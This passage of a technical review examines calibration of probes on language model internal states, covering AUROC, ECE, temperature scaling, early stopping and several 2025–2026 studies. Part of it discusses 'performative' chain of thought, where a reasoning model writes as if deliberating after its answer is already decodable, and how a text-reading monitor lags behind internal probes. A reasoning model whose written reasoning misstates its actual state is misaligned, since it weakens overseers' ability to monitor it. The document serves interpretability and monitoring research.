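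The probe still ranked answers well on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, but its ECE there was 39.8%. Qwen3-14B got 94% of these answers right, so the probe's mean confidence was probably about 55%. A temperature alone would not fully correct this, because it moves a two-outcome probe's probabilities towards or away from 50% but never across it. The probe also needs a new offset $b$, since it learned the old one on questions that the model answered correctly only 73% of the time.

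### What AUROC and ECE each miss

AUROC, the chance that a correct case gets a higher score than an incorrect one, depends only on the order of the scores. Temperature cannot change that order in a probe with two outcomes.

Suppose we test the two one-dimensional probes on new questions, half with $x = 1$ and half with $x = -1$. The model is right on 85% of the first group and 15% of the second. Both probes have an AUROC of 0.85. But at $x = 1$, one probe gives a probability of 70%, which is 15 points too low, and the other gives 97%, which is 12 points too high.

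ECE has the opposite weakness, because a low value doesn't show that a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) estimated whether a language model's calls to external software were correct. They applied the logit lens at every layer, took the top token at each position, and measured how similar the resulting text was to the final output. These features don't depend on temperature because they use only top tokens. A classifier combined them with the model's own probability for the call.

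For Llama3-8B, the best version of the classifier had a calibration error of 0.040, and a kernel-regression baseline had 0.039. Subramani and colleagues also scored each method's usefulness, giving one point for a correct call, minus one for an incorrect call and zero for no call. The classifier earned 0.100 points per query and the baseline earned 0.027, because the classifier was better at distinguishing correct calls from incorrect ones.

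Scale also matters when the penalty for mistakes sets the threshold. If an incorrect call loses nine points, the system should make only calls that are at least 90% likely to be correct. Applying this rule to the model's raw probabilities lost 0.323 points per query, which is worse than never making a call.

### Calibrated overall but wrong at each step

Researchers often check a probe's calibration on readings pooled from many points in the text. Suppose a probe gives its predicted answer a probability of 80% in 1,000 early readings and 1,000 late ones. The prediction matches the model's final answer in 65% of the early cases and 95% of the late ones. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so the probe looks perfectly calibrated, but it is overconfident early and underconfident late. Someone using it to estimate when the model decided would place the decision too early. Pooling layers can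 hide errors in the same way. Checking calibration separately for each layer and each part of the text reveals these errors, and fitting separate temperatures where necessary can correct them.

The mix of questions also gets harder later in the text, because the model finishes easy questions first. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. The model solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. Only 566 of the 1,500 answers were longer than 512 tokens, and most of these were to hard questions. A probe calibrated on answers of all lengths could therefore overestimate the chance that long ones are correct.

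David's probe predicted whether a model's final answer would be right after the model had produced four tokens of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84. It scored 0.77 among the easy questions and 0.72 among the hard ones, so part of its success came from telling the two groups apart. David also stopped every answer at 512 tokens. If unfinished answers counted as wrong, the probe may partly have predicted which answers would be long.

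David reports no calibration results, and the training method would have distorted them. It gave right and wrong answers equal total weight, regardless of how common each was. If only 30% of answers are right, a probe trained this way will output 50% for an answer whose true chance is 30%. The weighting barely affects AUROC, but it makes the probabilities unusable without correcting the offset.

### How early the answer is decodable

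Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the best-known claim that reasoning models know their answers early, in *Reasoning Theater*. They call a chain of thought "performative" if the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They mainly studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They tested the models on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU with 5,280 usable questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 harder science questions.

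They cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- An attention probe reads the internal states at all tokens so far. It learns which tokens to weight most heavily, averages their states with those weights, and applies a linear classifier to the average.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning at that point and makes the model choose an option immediately.
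- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the answer it points to, or declines if there is no clear sign.

They trained one attention probe per layer on MMLU, using randomly chosen stretches from the start of each response, and tested it on 528 other MMLU questions. They used the same probes on GPQA without retraining. On MMLU, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions. A linear probe that read only one token's state reached 31.9%, not far above chance. The evidence for the answer seems to be stored at particular tokens and not copied to every later one.

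On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor needed much more text. On GPQA, the probe and forced answering started much lower, and all three methods improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how quickly accuracy rises along the text. The table shows the average difference in slope between each method and the monitor:

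| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They interpret a value near zero as genuine reasoning, because the text and the internal states then become more informative at about the same rate. But a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also score zero, so the accuracy curves are better evidence. Those curves show the same contrast between easy and hard questions.

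Probe accuracy also varied with model size. The four smaller models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, their best probes averaged 55%, 64%, 72% and 73% accuracy, from the smallest model to the largest. In the smaller models, the answer was generally harder to decode early on. However, many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed, possibly because their training was unstable.

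All these results rest on accuracy, so they hold at any temperature. They show that the model's final answer can be decoded near the start of its reasoning for most easy questions but not for most hard ones. They don't show whether the probe works out part of the answer itself, for example by weighing evidence about each option that the model has not yet combined. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training a probe on random labels, which performed at chance. But random labels have no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so even a very capable probe would fail that test. Forced answering is better evidence, because the model itself produces the answer. Early in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU, the forced answer was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed.

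### When the probe reports 90%

Other claims in the study depend on the size of the probe's probabilities. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answers a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. It writes that it needs to recall the term, then goes through all four options three times, but the probe gives its final answer a probability above 90% from the start. A different scale would change the 90% figure, but the probe would still pick that answer from the start.

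Boppana and colleagues call a response "High Confidence" if the probe's confidence stays at 90% or more throughout. This was true of 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses. If the probe gives one option 90% and splits the rest equally among the other three, dividing its logits by a temperature of 1.5 would lower the 90% to 75%. A modest correction could therefore remove many responses from this group.

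GPT-OSS had fewer such responses, 124 of 514, but this doesn't show that it was less often certain. Its probes were trained for 10 passes through the data on normalised states, while the settings for DeepSeek-R1's probes list 20 passes and no normalisation. Both differences can change a probe's scale.

They used the two groups to test whether moments of apparent doubt are genuine. The monitor marked steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.020 of these moments per step in High Confidence responses and 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. A change of temperature would mostly alter which responses count as High Confidence, and that group would probably still have the lower rate. But the rates do not support the abstract's statement that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe,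 since the steadily confident responses had them about half as often as the rest.

Boppana and colleagues also looked for sudden changes of mind, which they defined as a shift of 20 percentage points in the top answer's probability between consecutive steps. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after such a shift as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA, and it varied substantially with the chosen size of shift and number of steps. Scale affects which shifts count. With two options, a rise from 50% to 70% counts, but at a temperature of 2 the same rise reaches only 60% and doesn't count.

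Their evidence for calibration is a set of plots for the most accurate probes. DeepSeek-R1's curves stay close to the ideal line on both tests, while GPT-OSS's probe was overconfident on GPQA. The paper gives no ECE and no breakdown by position in the text, so the probe could still be overconfident at the start of the reasoning, where the main claims apply. Plotting the probe's mean confidence and accuracy at each position would show whether it is. The table of High Confidence responses names a probe at layer 60, but the most accurate probe was at layer 32, so the plots don't show whether the table's probe was calibrated.

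They chose the learning rate and penalty by accuracy, which temperature does not affect, so they did not select for the good overall calibration. Cutting the penalty by a factor of 100 raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.0%, and the smallest penalty they tried gave the highest accuracy.

### Stopping the reasoning early

The probe can also save computation if the reasoning is stopped once the probe's top probability passes a threshold. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, perhaps because it refers to other thresholds.

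As with exits in layered networks, the probabilities used to decide when to stop don't need to be calibrated if one chooses the threshold based on accuracy measured on separate questions of the same kind.

Good calibration over all readings would not guarantee good calibration at the stopping point. The rule stops at the first reading above the threshold, so a noisy probe has many chances to be wrong. If noise pushes a wrong answer over the threshold at 2% of steps, independently each time, about a third of wrong answers will cross it within 20 steps. Calibration plots should therefore also include one restricted to the readings at which the system would stop.

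### Two probes that rank alike but differ in calibration

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to forecast news events. They used probes to estimate whether a forecast would turn out correct. They compared attention probes, probes that take a plain average over tokens, and covariance probes, which multiply pairs of learned features at each token and average the products. They trained all three kinds at each of the model's 36 layers and at seven points in the text.

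The attention and covariance probes separated correct from incorrect forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident. The covariance probe at layer 21 had an ECE of 0.044 on 3,020 forecasts, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities that the model stated in words. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76.

The study does not show whether the two kinds of probe differ in more than temperature. Sarfati and colleagues fitted no temperatures, arguing that it was enough to keep the version of each probe with the lowest validation loss. Choosing when to stop training in this way partly corrects the scale, but the attention probes stayed overconfident even so. We should also expect the two kinds of probe to have different scales, because doubling the size of every internal state doubles an attention probe's average (with its token weights held fixed) but quadruples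 the products in a covariance probe. Dividing the attention probe's log-odds by a fitted temperature might therefore remove most of the difference.

On competition mathematics problems, the probe for a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence had a better AUROC than the best alternative, 0.929 against 0.865. Its ECE was worse, at 0.143 against 0.125 for the model's stated confidence after recalibration. The probe's probabilities had not been recalibrated, so recalibrating both would be a fairer test.

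Sarfati and colleagues also forced a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster to answer before it had reasoned. On 67% of the test questions, its immediate answer matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Like the accuracy curves for MMLU, this match does not depend on a probe's scale.

They then measured the entropy of the model's immediate answers and divided the questions into thirds. In the third with the lowest entropy, where it was close to zero, these answers were right only about 56% of the time. In the middle and highest thirds, they were right 35% and 9% of the time. Entropy therefore helped sort the questions by how likely the model was to be right, but an entropy near zero showed that the model was committed to an answer, which was often wrong.

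### Splitting a gap between two readouts

When there are more than two classes, temperature can account for part of the difference in how well two readouts separate right from wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, tried to measure that part in small predictive-coding networks that sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The layers of a predictive-coding network adjust their activity to reduce the errors in their predictions of one another.

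Cacioli compared two readouts of the same network. One measured confidence as the gap between the top two softmax probabilities. The other fixed the output to each class in turn, let the network settle, and recorded the network's total prediction error, or energy. It measured confidence as the gap between the two lowest energies. Cacioli calls this second readout a probe, although it is not a trained probe in the usual sense.

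Across ten networks trained on log-loss, the softmax had an average AUROC of 0.841 and the energy readout 0.761. These networks' logit vectors had an average length of about 11.5, compared with 0.78 for similar networks trained on squared error. Cacioli divided the log-loss networks' logits by about 15 to match the shorter length. This lowered the softmax AUROC to 0.789, removing about 66% of its lead over the energy readout.

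The split depends on the temperature, as the paper's results at other values show:

| Temperature | Softmax AUROC | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.830 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.805 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.793 | 60% |
| 15 | 0.789 | 66% |
| 30 | 0.784 | 71% |

The AUROC levels off for a mathematical reason. At a very high temperature $T$ with $K$ classes, the gap between the top two probabilities is approximately

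$$p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} \approx \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{K\,T}.$$

Images then rank by the gap between their top two logits, and raising the temperature further doesn't change their order. At lower temperatures, the score also depends on the other eight classes, and that extra information helped here.

The 66% therefore differs from a miscalibration that a fitted temperature would correct. Cacioli chose the temperature to match the length of another network's logits, without fitting it to any loss. For an image with logits of average length, a temperature of 15 limits the top probability to about 20%, although the networks were right 78.5% of the time. The rescaling also closed the gap by making the softmax worse, while leaving the energy readout unchanged.

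Cacioli acknowledges several of these limits. The temperature test was not part of the study's preregistered plan, and all the experiments used one small network design and one dataset. Rescaling may affect scale and ranking together, so Cacioli describes the split between them as an approximation. Cacioli still suggests comparing new confidence measures with a temperature-scaled softmax. This is sensible if the temperature is fitted on held-out data, but choosing it to match logit lengths could weaken the softmax and make the new measure look better by comparison.

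### Whose confidence a probe measures

If a probe is well calibrated at every step, then among all the cases where it assigns 90% to an answer, that answer is the model's final answer nine times in ten. An observer can therefore use the probe to predict what the model will answer, but this doesn't show that the model itself has a confidence of 90%, or any internal estimate at all.

A probe could be perfectly calibrated just by recognising the subject of a question. If a model gets 80% of history questions and 40% of physics questions right, a probe that reports those two numbers is calibrated, even if nothing in the model represents its chance of being right. A better probe might give some history questions 95% and others 50%, and be just as well calibrated. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a probe's number is the model's confidence.

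The probes in *Reasoning Theater* predict which option the model will choose, whereas the forecasting probes predict whether the model will be right. When a model is firmly committed to a misconception, the first kind should give a high probability and the second a low one. In practice, correctness probes often miss such cases. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model gave the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average 67% probability of being correct.

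The same study found that its probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.95 over all answers but 0.74 when it had to rank right and wrong answers to the same question. On NQ-open, the figures were 0.83 and 0.59. A signal of doubt about a particular answer should help rank answers to the same question, so these results suggest that the probe mainly measures something like question difficulty.

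Some evidence suggests that probes also pick up something closer to the model's own estimate. Sarfati and colleagues removed articles from their forecaster's prompts or added misleading ones, then compared how the probe's output and the model's stated probability changed. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases. In 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, they still moved in the same direction 79% of the time. But the altered prompt could have affected both separately, so the agreement doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe reads.

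Forced answering is a more direct measure than a probe because its probabilities come from the model's own output, but they describe what the model would do after an unusual interruption. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning while the probe did not, so the interruption may disrupt the answer.

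An intervention would be stronger evidence than either. Researchers could change the internal state along the direction the probe reads, without changing which answer the model favours, and see whether the model then reasons for longer, reconsiders more often or states a different confidence. If its behaviour didn't change, the probe's 90% would be useful for predicting the model, but the model wouldn't be acting on it.
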